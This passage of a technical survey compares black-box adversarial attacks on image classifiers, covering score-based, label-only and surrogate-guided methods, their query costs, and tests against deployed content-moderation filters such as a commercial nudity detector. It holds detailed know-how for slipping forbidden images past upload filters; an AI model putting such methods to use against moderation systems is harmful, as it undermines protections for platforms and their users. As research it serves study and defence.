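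The choice of directions matters a good deal. The simplest set has one direction per pixel value. Another consists of smooth wave patterns, which spread each change across the whole picture. *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) tested several sets and found that the waves worked about as well as directions calculated from model gradients, and that both worked much better than single pixels. It concluded that the waves were probably close to the best single fixed set for SimBA.

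Square Attack, introduced by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), makes larger changes. The attacker picks a square at a random position, changes the pixel values inside it by as much as the perturbation limit allows, and keeps the change if it improves the result. The squares get smaller on a fixed schedule. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) links the square shape to convolutional networks, whose filters process small patches of neighbouring pixels.

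Every query in random search tests a candidate for the finished image, whereas NES uses most of its queries to measure scores around the current image, on test images that the attacker then discards. Random search also works on models whose gradients are misleading, because it doesn't follow a gradient. On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and colleagues needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than the best previous attack under the maximum norm, at least when any wrong label would do.

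### Scores against transfer

Two early studies compared score-based attacks with attacks prepared on another model, and both found that the score-based attacks did clearly better. *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms* (Bhagoji, He and colleagues, 2018) tested untargeted one-step attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The finite-difference attack fooled the victim models much more often than an attack transferred from a different network trained on the same dataset, and did almost as well as an attack that used the real gradient.

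They also tried to reduce the number of queries by nudging eight randomly chosen pixel values at once and giving all eight the same estimated slope. The table shows their results for untargeted attacks that query the victim. The perturbation limit was 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Attack | MNIST success (%) | MNIST queries | CIFAR-10 success (%) | CIFAR-10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
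| Finite differences, one step | 92.9 | 1,568 | 86.0 | 6,144 |
| Groups of eight, one step | 61.5 | 196 | 66.8 | 768 |
| Finite differences, many steps | 100.0 | 62,720 | 100.0 | 61,440 |
| Groups of eight, many steps | 98.4 | 8,000 | 99.0 | 7,680 |
| Random directions (SPSA) | 96.7 | 8,000 | 88.0 | 7,680 |

Several rough steps worked better than one accurate step. On CIFAR-10, ten steps with grouped estimates fooled the victim 99.0% of the time, compared with 86.0% for a single step with a full measurement, which used only slightly fewer queries. SPSA, a close relative of NES that tries one random direction per step, did worse than grouping. Bhagoji and colleagues found SPSA much more sensitive to step sizes, so better settings might have narrowed the gap.

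Chen and colleagues compared ZOO with an extracted surrogate trained by Papernot's method. They gave the surrogate the same architecture as the victim, which should have helped it. ZOO still fooled the victims on every image in the untargeted tests, while the better of two surrogate attacks reached 40.6% on MNIST and 76.1% on CIFAR-10. The gap was wider for targeted attacks. ZOO succeeded 98.9% of the time on MNIST and 96.8% on CIFAR-10, while the best surrogate attacks reached only 26.74% and 11.48%.

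These comparisons of success rates don't hold the number of queries equal. In the first study, the transferred examples took no queries to prepare, while one-step finite differences took thousands per CIFAR-10 image. In the second, training the surrogate took fewer than 5,000 queries in total, while ZOO used, by Bhagoji and colleagues' count, about 510,000 for each CIFAR-10 image and 1.5 million for each digit. Both studies also used early transfer methods, and the newer ones in Wang and colleagues' benchmark perform far better. The advantage of using scores over transfer is therefore probably much smaller now for untargeted attacks on ordinary models. It has probably shrunk less for targeted attacks, where transfer still often fails.

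The number of queries needed also depends on the service. Bhagoji and colleagues fooled one of Clarifai's content-moderation models on 95.2% of 21 images with only about 200 queries per image. Rounding the scores can also weaken the attack, because the attacker measures a slope of zero if a small nudge doesn't change the rounded score. When the researchers rounded the scores of their own undefended models to two decimal places, none of their gradient-estimation attacks succeeded more than 28.0% of the time with the same settings.

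### A later ranking

*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 attacks that query the victim, 16 of them score-based, under common conditions in a single codebase. Its ImageNet tests used 1,000 photographs, one from each class. Square Attack was the best of the random-search methods, and SignHunter was the best of those that estimate a gradient from queries alone. MCG and PRGF, which also use a surrogate to guide the search, did better than both.

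NES now looks weak compared with other score-based methods. With a large limit of 32/255, it succeeded 79% of the time, while all the others reached 100%. Success rates at that limit can't distinguish the other methods from each other, but with a tiny limit of 1/255, no method exceeded 31%. The ranking also has the problem with query averages described earlier, because Zheng and colleagues averaged queries over successful attacks only.

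Most attacks also needed more queries for each percentage point of success against ConvNeXt and ViT, two newer networks, than against the older ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Zheng and colleagues' plots suggest that the newer networks divide images into larger, less fragmented regions, so a photograph must often be altered more before its label changes. Results also varied widely between photographs. No method worked on some, and others took a great many queries. Averages over 1,000 photographs were stable, but they are a poor guide to how many queries a particular photograph will need.

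The attacks succeeded less often on smaller images, even though measuring a full gradient takes fewer queries when there are fewer pixel values. With fewer pixel values to change, the attacker has fewer ways to reach a decision boundary, and the nearest one tends to be further away.

### When ignoring the score works better

Cloud Vision returned only some of its scores. Suya and colleagues found only one existing attack for this setting, the NES attack from the Cloud Vision paper. They adapted Square Attack to the same setting and compared the two in targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries per image, against a model that returned only its top label and that label's score. As the number of queries grew, the adapted Square Attack performed much better than the NES attack.

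Suya and colleagues then added SignFlip, an attack designed for victims that return only a label. It keeps the chosen wrong label at the top throughout the search and does not use the score. SignFlip beat the adapted Square Attack at most query counts despite using less information.

An attacker who receives the top score can always ignore it and run SignFlip, so the best possible attack with the score must do at least as well as the best one without it. The result therefore points to weak methods rather than a useless score. Suya and colleagues' first attempts suggested that adding the score to a label-only attack was not straightforward either, but they expect large gains from better use of partial scores, because attacks that see every score almost always succeed. A low success rate in a little-studied setting is therefore poor evidence that an operator's model is safe. The median of 49,624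 queries for an attack with only the top score comes from the first method anyone tried, and an attacker today could probably manage with fewer.

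## Attacking with labels alone, and the price of a flagged query

SignFlip is one of many decision-based attacks. These attacks need only the label the victim model returns, so they work even on a filter that simply accepts or refuses each uploaded picture.

Without scores, an attacker learns almost nothing from most small changes to an image, because the label changes only at the decision boundary, the surface that separates images with different labels. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) explains that attackers therefore have to search in a narrow region around that boundary.

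### Starting from the wrong label

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the first label-only attack that worked on deep networks for ordinary photographs. Like the Cloud Vision team, they started with an image that already had the wrong label and gradually made it look like the original. In one example, they changed a photograph of a Dalmatian in small steps until, after about 10,000 queries, a person would see only a tiger cat but the victim still labelled it "Dalmatian". If any wrong label will do, the attacker can start from random noise.

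Their method, the Boundary Attack, repeats three steps:

1. The attacker moves the picture a short way in a random sideways direction, which keeps it at the same distance from the original, and checks the label.
2. If the label is still wrong, the attacker moves the picture slightly towards the original and checks again.
3. If the label is wrong after both moves, the attacker keeps the new picture. Otherwise the attacker goes back to the old one.

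The labels also help the attacker choose how far to move sideways. Up close, the boundary is almost flat, so about half of all short sideways moves should keep the wrong label. If far fewer do, the moves are too long for the boundary to look flat, and the attacker shortens them.

On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack's finished pictures were about as close to the originals as those made by the best attacks that use the gradient. But the Boundary Attack took about 1.2 million queries per picture, while DeepFool, which uses the gradient, ran the network forwards or backwards only 44 times. At the 1,800 requests a minute that Google's image service allowed in 2019, 1.2 million queries would take about 11 hours. An attacker who only needs the change to be too small to notice can stop much sooner.

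The method is wasteful because the attacker discards every failed move, although each failure contains some information about where the boundary lies.

### From one-bit answers to a gradient

Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, found a way to turn labels into a number that an attacker can improve gradually. For an original image $x$ with true label $y$, they defined the distance to the boundary in a direction θ as

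$$g(\theta) = \min\left\{\lambda > 0 : f\left(x + \lambda\frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|}\right) \neq y\right\}$$

This is how far the attacker must move the image in that direction before the label changes. The attacker measures this distance by binary search, starting with a wrongly labelled image in that direction. The attacker queries the point halfway between that image and the original, keeps the half in which the label changes, and repeats. Ten queries narrow the interval to about a thousandth of its original length.

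The distance usually changes smoothly as the direction turns. An attacker can therefore measure it in two nearby directions, estimate the slope by finite differences, and turn towards a shorter distance. This attack, called OPT, also works on models that have no gradient, such as collections of decision trees. But measuring each distance takes a separate binary search, so one image can take 20,000 queries.

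*Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) avoided most of these searches. To choose a direction, the attacker only needs to know whether the boundary is closer there, which takes one query. The attacker takes the distance already measured in the old direction and queries the picture at that distance in the new one. If the model mislabels that picture, the boundary is closer in the new direction; otherwise it is further away. The attacker does this for 200 random changes of direction, then adds up the changes that brought the boundary closer and subtracts the others. On ResNet-50, with 30,000 queries, Sign-OPT found misclassified versions within a Euclidean distance of 3.0 of the original for 50% of test photographs, compared with 14.0% for OPT and 16.6% for the Boundary Attack.

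HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, developed separately, applies the same idea around a picture $x_t$ that lies on the boundary:

$$\widetilde{\nabla S} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(x_t + \delta u_b)\,u_b$$

Each $u_b$ is a random vector of length 1, δ is the small distance the attacker moves along it, and φ is the victim's one-bit answer, which is +1 if the label is wrong (the attacker's goal) and −1 if it is right.

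Suppose a picture has only two pixel values, $a$ and $b$, and the victim gives the wrong label whenever $2a + b$ is more than 4. The attacker doesn't know this rule but has found a picture on the boundary, $(1, 2)$. With δ = 0.1 and four directions, the queries go as follows.

| Direction | Picture queried | $2a + b$ | Label | Answer times direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1.1, 2) | 4.2 | wrong | (1, 0) |
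| (0, 1) | (1, 2.1) | 4.1 | wrong | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, −0.8) | (1.06, 1.92) | 4.04 | wrong | (0.6, −0.8) |
| (−0.8, −0.6) | (0.92, 1.94) | 3.78 | right | (0.8, 0.6) |

The average of the last column, $(0.6, 0.2)$, is the attacker's estimate. The shortest way across the boundary is in the direction $(2, 1)$, so the estimate is about 8 degrees off, even though the attacker saw only four labels. The attacker can't tell from the labels how steep the gradient is, but needs only its direction. Chen and colleagues proved that, on average, the estimate points in exactly the right direction as δ shrinks to zero.

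The estimate works only very close to the boundary. Deep inside the wrongly labelled region, every answer is +1, and the average of the random directions is noise. When an image has many pixel values, even a small gap causes this, because a random direction almost always runs nearly parallel to the boundary and doesn't cross it. An attacker using HopSkipJump therefore begins each round with a precise binary search for the boundary. The attacker then queries 100 or more random directions, averages them, and takes a step along the estimated gradient, halving the step until the image has the wrong label. The next round's binary search moves the image back towards the original.

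The table shows the median Euclidean distance between each attack's images and the original photographs in the HopSkipJump paper's tests on ResNet-50. A distance of 10 corresponds to an average change of about 7 out of 255 brightness steps per pixel value.

| Attack | Any wrong label, 1,000 queries | Any wrong label, 5,000 | Any wrong label, 20,000 | Chosen label, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 | 40.92 |
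| OPT | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 | 53.78 |
| HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 | 10.95 |

HopSkipJump came closest at every budget. The paper did not include Sign-OPT, but Cheng and colleagues compared the two on small images and found they needed similar numbers of queries.

### Searching without a gradient

Most of these attacks were built for the Euclidean norm. *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) was designed for the maximum norm, where the most effective change usually moves every pixel value by the full amount allowed. The attacker therefore only has to choose whether to raise or lower each value, so a direction is a list of plus and minus signs.

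The attacker starts with a direction of all plus signs and flips the signs in large blocks, then in smaller and smaller ones. After each flip, the attacker queries the model once, at the current best distance along the new direction. If the model labels that point correctly, the new direction is no better, and the attacker undoes the flip. If the label is wrong, the attacker runs a binary search to measure the new, shorter distance.

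With a perturbation limit of 0.05 (about 13 brightness steps) and a budget of 10,000 queries, RayS fooled ResNet-50 on 99.8% of 1,000 photographs, using 574 queries on average. In the same test, Sign-OPT succeeded on 36.0%, HopSkipJump on 19.9% and OPT on 14.2%. HopSkipJump had the lowest median number of queries, 183 against 296 for RayS, but only because the median excluded the four-fifths of photographs on which it failed.

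The figure of 19.9% for HopSkipJump is probably much too low. In the paper that introduced it, the attack reached a median maximum change of 0.017 after 5,000 queries on a ResNet-50, so at least half of the photographs were well within Chen and Gu's limit. Those tests used only 100 photographs from ten classes, but *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) also found HopSkipJump more successful than Chen and Gu did. In that study, HopSkipJump needed 3,591 queries to bring the median change down to 8/255 and RayS needed 328, so RayS is still clearly more efficient at that limit.

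Debenedetti and colleagues also counted how each attack uses its queries. A single check tests whether one picture gets the wrong label, while a distance measurement requires a whole search for the boundary.

| Attack | Norm | Queries spent on single checks | Queries spent on distance measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | $\ell_2$ | 100% | 0% |
| OPT | $\ell_2$ | 2% | 98% |
| Sign-OPT | $\ell_2$ | 77% | 23% |
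| HopSkipJump | $\ell_2$ | 93% | 7% |
| RayS | $\ell_\infty$ | 36% | 64% |

Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump improve on OPT mainly by replacing distance measurements with single checks. A check is less precise, but an attacker can make many of them with the queries that one measurement takes. RayS uses most of its queries for measurements but still needs few in total, because the attacker measures a new distance only after a check has shown that it will be shorter.

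### What an attacker loses without scores

RayS's 99.8% isn't directly comparable with the label-only result in the survey by Suya and colleagues, because RayS only had to produce any wrong label, while the survey's figure comes from a discussion of targeted attacks, which must produce a chosen label. The survey put the best label-only attack at about 20% success within 10,000 queries, compared with near-perfect success when the attacker sees the score for every class.

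After 20,000 queries on ResNet-50, HopSkipJump's median maximum change was 0.007 when any wrong label would do and 0.091 when the attacker had to produce a chosen one. The second figure is about 23 brightness steps, more than the survey's usual limit of 16. Targeted attacks are harder partly because the attacker starts with a photograph of the chosen class, which may look nothing like the original. Chen and colleagues suspect that the search can get stuck on the way.

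The lack of scores is therefore a serious obstacle for an attacker who needs one particular label out of a thousand, but a much smaller one against a filter that only accepts or refuses, because such a filter has only one possible wrong answer.

### The price of a refused upload

Debenedetti and colleagues considered someone who wants to post a forbidden picture on a social network that checks every upload with a classifier. If the classifier accepts an upload, the network simply posts it. If the classifier flags it as forbidden, the network refuses it and may also restrict, suspend or close the account. The attacker can open another account, but that takes time or money. Counting all queries equally, as earlier papers did, misses this difference, so the researchers proposed a different measure:

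$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\cdot c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\cdot c_{\text{flagged}}$$

Here $Q_{\text{total}}$ is the total number of queries, and $c_0$ is the basic cost of sending one, such as bandwidth or a share of the daily upload limit. $Q_{\text{flagged}}$ is the number of flagged queries, and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the extra cost of each. Flagged queries are those the classifier labels as forbidden, regardless of what they actually show. They include a harmless photograph of a puppy that the classifier mistakes for forbidden content, but not a successful adversarial example.

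Social networks don't publish the details of their filters, so the researchers used public rules to estimate how much worse a flagged query is for an attacker than an ordinary one. Meta restricted an account for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but allowed 1,000 photographs in a single album. X allowed 2,400 posts a day and suspended accounts after "repeated violations", which the researchers guessed meant five to ten. They concluded that a flagged query is roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times worse. This is an educated guess, and the ratio will differ on other services.

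To measure how many of each attack's queries would have been flagged, they attacked a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and treated each photograph's original label as the forbidden one. The Euclidean attacks had to reach a median distance of 10, and the maximum-norm attacks a median change of 8/255. The last two columns of the table apply the formula with $c_0 = 1$ and two values of $c_{\text{flagged}}$. The results in these columns are approximate because they combine medians.

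| Attack | Norm | All queries | Flagged queries | Cost if $c_{\text{flagged}} = 10$ | Cost if $c_{\text{flagged}} = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | $\ell_2$ | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) | 59,481 | 4,984,731 |
| Boundary Attack | $\ell_2$ | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) | 42,985 | 3,847,555 |
| Sign-OPT | $\ell_2$ | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) | 18,153 | 1,530,873 |
| HopSkipJump | $\ell_2$ | 1,752 | 953 (54%) | 11,282 | 954,752 |
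| HopSkipJump | $\ell_\infty$ | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) | 21,481 | 1,792,591 |
| RayS | $\ell_\infty$ | 328 | 244 (74%) | 2,768 | 244,328 |

Weighted query totals are comparable only within one norm, because a Euclidean distance of 10 and a maximum change of 8/255 are different goals. RayS's total of 244,328 therefore can't be compared directly with the 954,752 for the Euclidean HopSkipJump. Compared with the maximum-norm HopSkipJump, RayS needs about 11 times fewer queries. When each flagged query counts as 1,000 ordinary ones, that advantage falls to about 7 times, because the victim flags a larger share of RayS's queries.

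At that ratio, ordinary queries make up about 0.2% or less of the cost of every attack in the table. If a network closed an account after ten violations, altering one typical photograph would use up about 25 accounts with RayS and 96 with the Euclidean HopSkipJump.

At least half of every attack's queries were flagged because of how the attacks work. An attacker who tries random directions from a point on a nearly flat boundary lands on the forbidden side about half the time. The Boundary Attack has a larger share of its queries flagged because it also repeatedly tries to move towards the original, which is forbidden. In RayS, most flips don't help, and the victim flags the query that checks each unhelpful flip. The victim also flags 78% of the queries in RayS's binary searches, probably because a new distance is usually only slightly shorter than the old one, so most of the points searched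 are on the forbidden side.

Debenedetti and colleagues found that attackers can cut the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, but sometimes only by sending hundreds of times as many ordinary ones. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) extended the approach to any relative weighting of flagged and ordinary queries.

Ordinary queries can also become a burden if an attack needs enough of them. At X's limit of 2,400 posts a day, one account would need more than a year to make a million ordinary posts, and making them all in one day would take more than 400 accounts. The formula also leaves out the chance that the operator recognises the attack from its sequence of queries, even if the classifier accepts most of them.

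Flagged queries affect the other routes as well. A typical score-based attack starts from the forbidden original, so the victim flags nearly every query until the attack succeeds. A ready-made public surrogate avoids this problem, but an extracted surrogate must learn what the filter refuses as well as what it accepts, so the attacker must send some forbidden pictures to train it. Debenedetti and colleagues did not measure how many, though the number affects whether extracting a copy is worthwhile.

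### Whole-number pixels

Most of these experiments used models running on the researchers' own machines, and those models accept any pixel value between 0 and 1. Real services usually take 8-bit images, in which each value is a whole number from 0 to 255. The smallest possible change to a value is then 1/255, or about 0.004, on the scale from 0 to 1, and many decision-based attacks rely on much smaller changes.

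HopSkipJump is an extreme case because its published settings make δ equal to the picture's current distance from the original divided by the number of pixel values. For a photograph with 150,528 values at a distance of 10, δ is about 0.00007. Spread over the whole picture, that changes each value by roughly 1/23,000 of a brightness step, and rounding removes almost all of the change. The victim would receive nearly the same picture every time, so its answers would reveal very little about the gradient. An attacker can make δ larger, but the estimate then becomes less accurate because the boundary curves.

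RayS works better here because it changes every pixel value by the same, fairly large amount. But it normally measures distances to within 0.001, which distinguishes about 31 distances between zero and 8/255, while whole-number pixel values allow only eight. A flip that shortens the distance by half a brightness step therefore appears to have no effect, and the attacker discards it, even though several such flips together might have helped.

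Debenedetti and colleagues tested RayS on a commercial detector of nudity and adult content, using 200 ImageNet photographs that another classifier had labelled unsafe. The detector rated each picture from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a 4 or 5 as flagged. RayS needed 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, to reach a median change of 32/255. This is four times the change it reached on ResNet-50 with 328 queries. The change was visible, but a person could still tell what the pictures showed. The researchers think rounding is the likely reason for the larger change, but the detector may also have been harder to fool for other reasons.

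Brendel and colleagues also found a deployed service harder to fool in most cases when they attacked two of Clarifai's models in 2017, one that recognised brands and one that recognised celebrities. On ResNet-50, their altered pictures differed from the originals by a root-mean-square average of less than a tenth of a brightness step per pixel value. An 8-bit picture can be that close to the original only if more than 99% of its values are unchanged. On Clarifai, most of the changes averaged between 8 and 25 steps by the same measure, and some left slightly noticeable noise. A few pictures, including one with a Shell logo, needed changes about as small as those on ResNet-50.

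There is little other evidence from real services. Debenedetti and colleagues note that the few earlier tests of decision-based attacks on commercial systems used only three to five images each, because the researchers had to pay for every query.

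## Using the copy's gradient to choose the queries

In most direct attacks the attacker tries random directions, and on a large photograph nearly all of them are close to useless. An attacker who also has a surrogate can compute its gradient without querying the victim and use it to help choose directions. In *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019) worked out how much to rely on the surrogate's gradient. They called their method the prior-guided random gradient-free attack, or P-RGF. Sign-OPT is by a different Cheng.

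### Tilting the random directions

P-RGF needs a victim that returns confidence scores. It builds on the plain random estimator, which combines the slopes measured along $q$ random directions. P-RGF differs only in how the attacker picks each direction $u$:

$$u = \sqrt{\lambda}\,v + \sqrt{1-\lambda}\,r$$

Here $v$ is the surrogate's gradient at the current image, scaled to length 1, and $r$ is a random direction of length 1 perpendicular to $v$. The number λ is the share of $u$'s squared length that lies along $v$. With λ = 1, every query tests the surrogate's direction, and with λ = 0, the attacker searches only directions perpendicular to it. Ordinary random directions correspond to λ = 1/D, where $D$ is the number of pixel values.

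The best λ depends on α, the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the victim's. A cosine of 1 means that the two point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. (If α is negative, the attacker flips the sign of $v$.) Cheng and colleagues derived the λ that minimises the expected squared error of the estimate, ignoring its length because the attacker uses only its direction:

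$$\lambda^* = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \alpha^2 \le \dfrac{1}{D+2q-2} \\[2ex] \dfrac{(1-\alpha^2)\left(\alpha^2(D+2q-2)-1\right)}{2\alpha^2Dq-\alpha^4D(D+2q-2)-1} & \text{in between} \\[2ex] 1 & \text{if } \alpha^2 \ge \dfrac{2q-1}{D+2q-2} \end{cases}$$

The attacker doesn't know α but can estimate it with few queries. One query along $v$ gives the victim's slope in that direction, and α is that slope divided by the length of the victim's gradient. To estimate the length, the attacker measures the slopes along ten random directions and scales up, since the squared slope along a random direction is on average 1/D of the squared length. The length changes slowly, so Cheng and colleagues measured it only once every ten steps. Estimating α therefore adds about two queries per step.

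### What a hint is worth in queries

Cheng and colleagues used $q$ = 50 on images with about 270,000 values. Random directions alone then give an estimate whose expected cosine with the true gradient is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{q}{D+q-1}} = \sqrt{\frac{50}{270{,}049}} \approx 0.014$$

That is an angle of more than 89 degrees, so a surrogate can be very inaccurate and still do better. By the rule above, once α exceeds $\sqrt{99/270{,}098}$, or about 0.019, the attacker should use the surrogate alone, taking the step along $v$ and saving the 50 queries.

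Putting other values of α into the same formulas gives the following table.

| Surrogate's cosine α | Best λ | Cosine of the resulting estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.0136 |
| 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.0138 |
| 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.0146 |
| 0.015 | 0.025 | 0.0163 |
| 0.018 | 0.079 | 0.0181 |
| 0.020 | 1 | 0.0200 |

Mixing the two sources improves the estimate by at most about 15% over the better source alone, so most of P-RGF's savings probably come from the steps where the attacker skips the 50 queries.

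The formula for random directions also gives the number of queries that a surrogate replaces. Setting the expected cosine equal to α and solving for $q$ gives

$$q \approx \frac{\alpha^2(D-1)}{1-\alpha^2}$$

For α = 0.05, an angle of about 87 degrees, this comes to 677 queries. An attacker without the surrogate would need that many queries at every step to get an equally good direction.

### Results on ImageNet

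Cheng and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, allowing 10,000 queries per image and counting any wrong label as a success. They limited the Euclidean size of the perturbation to the equivalent of a root-mean-square change of about 8 brightness steps per pixel value. The surrogate was an ordinary ResNet-152. The table gives the average number of queries per success.

| Attack | Inception-v3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
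|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 1,309 | 749 | 673 |
| P-RGF, λ fixed at 0.5 | 1,119 | 710 | 635 |
| P-RGF, λ fixed at 0.05 | 1,021 | 624 | 511 |
| P-RGF, best λ at each step | 745 | 331 | 265 |
| Bandits, no surrogate | 874 | 278 | 512 |

P-RGF with the best λ needed on average 43% fewer queries than random directions on Inception-v3 and 61% fewer on ResNet-50, the victim most like the surrogate. These averages leave out failures, but this matters little because both attacks succeeded on at least 97.7% of the images. If every failure used its full 10,000 queries, the averages on Inception-v3 would be about 1,540 for random directions and 940 for P-RGF. Under the maximum norm, P-RGF cut the average from 1,565 to 979 on Inception-v3 and from 990 to 507 on ResNet-50.

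No fixed λ did nearly as well, partly because the surrogate's usefulness changed during an attack. The cosine between the two gradients was highest at the start and then fell, and the best λ fell with it. One likely reason is that the early steps exploit weaknesses both models share. After that, the attacker has to find weaknesses particular to the victim, and the surrogate can't help with those.

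The Bandits attack in the last row is a useful check because its hints don't come from a surrogate. As *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) explains, the attacker reuses what earlier steps revealed about the gradient and assumes that neighbouring pixels behave alike. On VGG-16, Bandits needed fewer queries than P-RGF but failed on 5.1% of the images, compared with 0.4% for P-RGF.

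Cheng and colleagues also combined P-RGF with the assumption about neighbouring pixels. They drew the random part of each direction as a coarse 50-by-50 pattern and enlarged it to fit the photograph. This reduced P-RGF to 649 queries on Inception-v3 and 232 on ResNet-50, but it helped the attack without a surrogate even more, reducing it to 910 and 429. The surrogate therefore saved 29% of the queries on Inception-v3, down from 43%. This is consistent with the formula, since random directions do better when there are fewer values to search and a coarse pattern has only 7,500.

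### The objection that gradients are almost orthogonal

Two papers cast doubt on using the copy's gradient to choose the queries. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared the gradients of five ImageNet networks on the same photographs. The average cosine between the gradients of any two networks was only 0.01 to 0.04, and Liu, Chen and colleagues concluded that the gradients were almost at right angles.

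In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) hypothesized that a surrogate's gradient would help direct the search. They ran attacks on surrogates for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and compared the surrogate's gradient with the victim's at the intermediate images. The cosines were again close to zero. They concluded that simply combining the two gradients wouldn't work and suggested that the gradients of deep networks may be too noisy. They noted that Cheng and colleagues had tested P-RGF only on untargeted attacks, and left open whether a more sophisticated method could do better.

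A cosine near zero means something different on a small image than on a large one. The calculation below, which is in neither paper, applies the formulas from P-RGF to images of four sizes.

| Image | Pixel values | Cosine from 50 random directions | Queries that α = 0.02 replaces | Queries that α = 0.05 replaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 0.245 | 0.3 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3,072 | 0.127 | 1 | 8 |
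| 224-by-224 photograph | 150,528 | 0.018 | 60 | 377 |
| 299-by-299 photograph | about 270,000 | 0.014 | 108 | 677 |

On a handwritten digit, a gradient estimated from 50 random directions already has a cosine of about 0.245 with the target's gradient. A surrogate with a cosine of 0.05 replaces only two queries per step there, but hundreds per step on a large photograph. Suya and colleagues took their measurements on the two kinds of image where a weak surrogate helps least.

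The ImageNet figures come from Liu and colleagues and look fairly promising when converted into queries. On 224-by-224 photographs, a surrogate with the lowest average cosine (0.01) would replace about 15 queries per step, and one with the highest (0.04) would replace about 241. The average between ResNet-152 and ResNet-50 was 0.03. An attacker with 50 queries per step at that image size should use the surrogate alone if the cosine is above about 0.026. Cheng and colleagues' largest saving also came from a test in which the surrogate and the victim had roughly these two designs.

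Liu and colleagues' paper also gives evidence that weak agreement can matter. For one photograph of an anemone fish, they mapped how each network's label changed along VGG-16's gradient and along a random direction perpendicular to it. The five networks' boundaries lay close together, and all were closer to the photograph along the gradient than along the random direction.

The calculation uses an average cosine, which hides differences between photographs. The surrogate also becomes less helpful during an attack, so a cosine measured on the original image overstates what an attacker can expect later. The formulas assume that the attacker can measure slopes exactly, which rounded scores would prevent. *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* (2021), a later analysis of how quickly P-RGF and similar methods reach a solution, makes the same assumption and lists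 it as a limitation.

The choice of surrogate also matters. *RobustBlack* (2024) compared victim and surrogate gradients on 1,000 ImageNet photographs using cosine similarity. For victims trained to resist attacks, the gradients were more similar to those of surrogates trained the same way than to those of ordinary surrogates, even when the victim and surrogate had very different architectures and sizes.

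### Getting more from each surrogate

P-RGF takes only one direction from a surrogate at each step. If that direction is poor, the attacker falls back on random directions. Later methods are designed to provide better directions, or more of them.

The attacker can replace the plain gradient with a direction from a stronger transfer attack, as *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability* (2020) did within P-RGF. The attacker can also use the victim's answers to update the surrogate throughout the attack, as in LeBA. These updates might slow the fading that Cheng and colleagues observed.

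ODS-RGF (ODS stands for output diversified sampling) gets many directions from the same surrogate. For each direction, the attacker gives every label a new random weight between −1 and 1, adds up the surrogate's outputs with those weights, and uses the gradient of the sum as the direction. These directions then replace the random noise in the plain estimator. The surrogate and the victim only have to respond to similar kinds of change, so the same change no longer has to raise the loss on both.

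With 1,000 labels, the directions from one surrogate span at most 1,000 dimensions, while the whole image has 270,000. If the directions were spread evenly over those 1,000 dimensions, 50 queries would give an estimate whose expected cosine with the victim's gradient is about 0.22 times the fraction of that gradient's length lying within them. ODS-RGF would then beat random noise if that fraction exceeded about 6%. This is a rough guide because real ODS directions aren't spread evenly. A simpler baseline has since beaten the method.

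Other attacks learn from surrogates in advance and don't need their gradients during the search. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes two. In CGAttack, the attacker trains a model of what adversarial changes tend to look like, keeps part of it fixed, and adjusts the rest using the victim's answers. In DifAttack, the attacker trains a network on pairs of clean and adversarial images to separate the features that make an image adversarial from those that determine its appearance. During the attack, the attacker uses queries only to adjust the adversarial features.

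### When the victim returns only labels

A surrogate's gradient is harder to use when the victim returns no scores. In attacks like OPT and Sign-OPT, measuring a single slope precisely requires a binary search for the decision boundary.

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, first needed the gradient of the distance to the surrogate's boundary. That distance also comes from a binary search, which an attacker can't differentiate. They therefore found the point where the current direction crosses the surrogate's boundary, and took the gradient there of the surrogate's output for the correct label minus its highest output for any other label. They proved that this gradient is proportional to the gradient of the distance.

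They then tried two ways of using the surrogate's gradient. The first, Prior-Sign-OPT, treats the surrogate's direction like any of the random directions in Sign-OPT and checks once whether the boundary is closer that way. The surrogate's direction therefore gets no more weight than a random one, however accurate it is. Even when it matches the true gradient exactly (α = 1), the resulting estimate has a cosine of only $1/\sqrt{q}$ with that gradient, or 0.07 for q = 200 directions.

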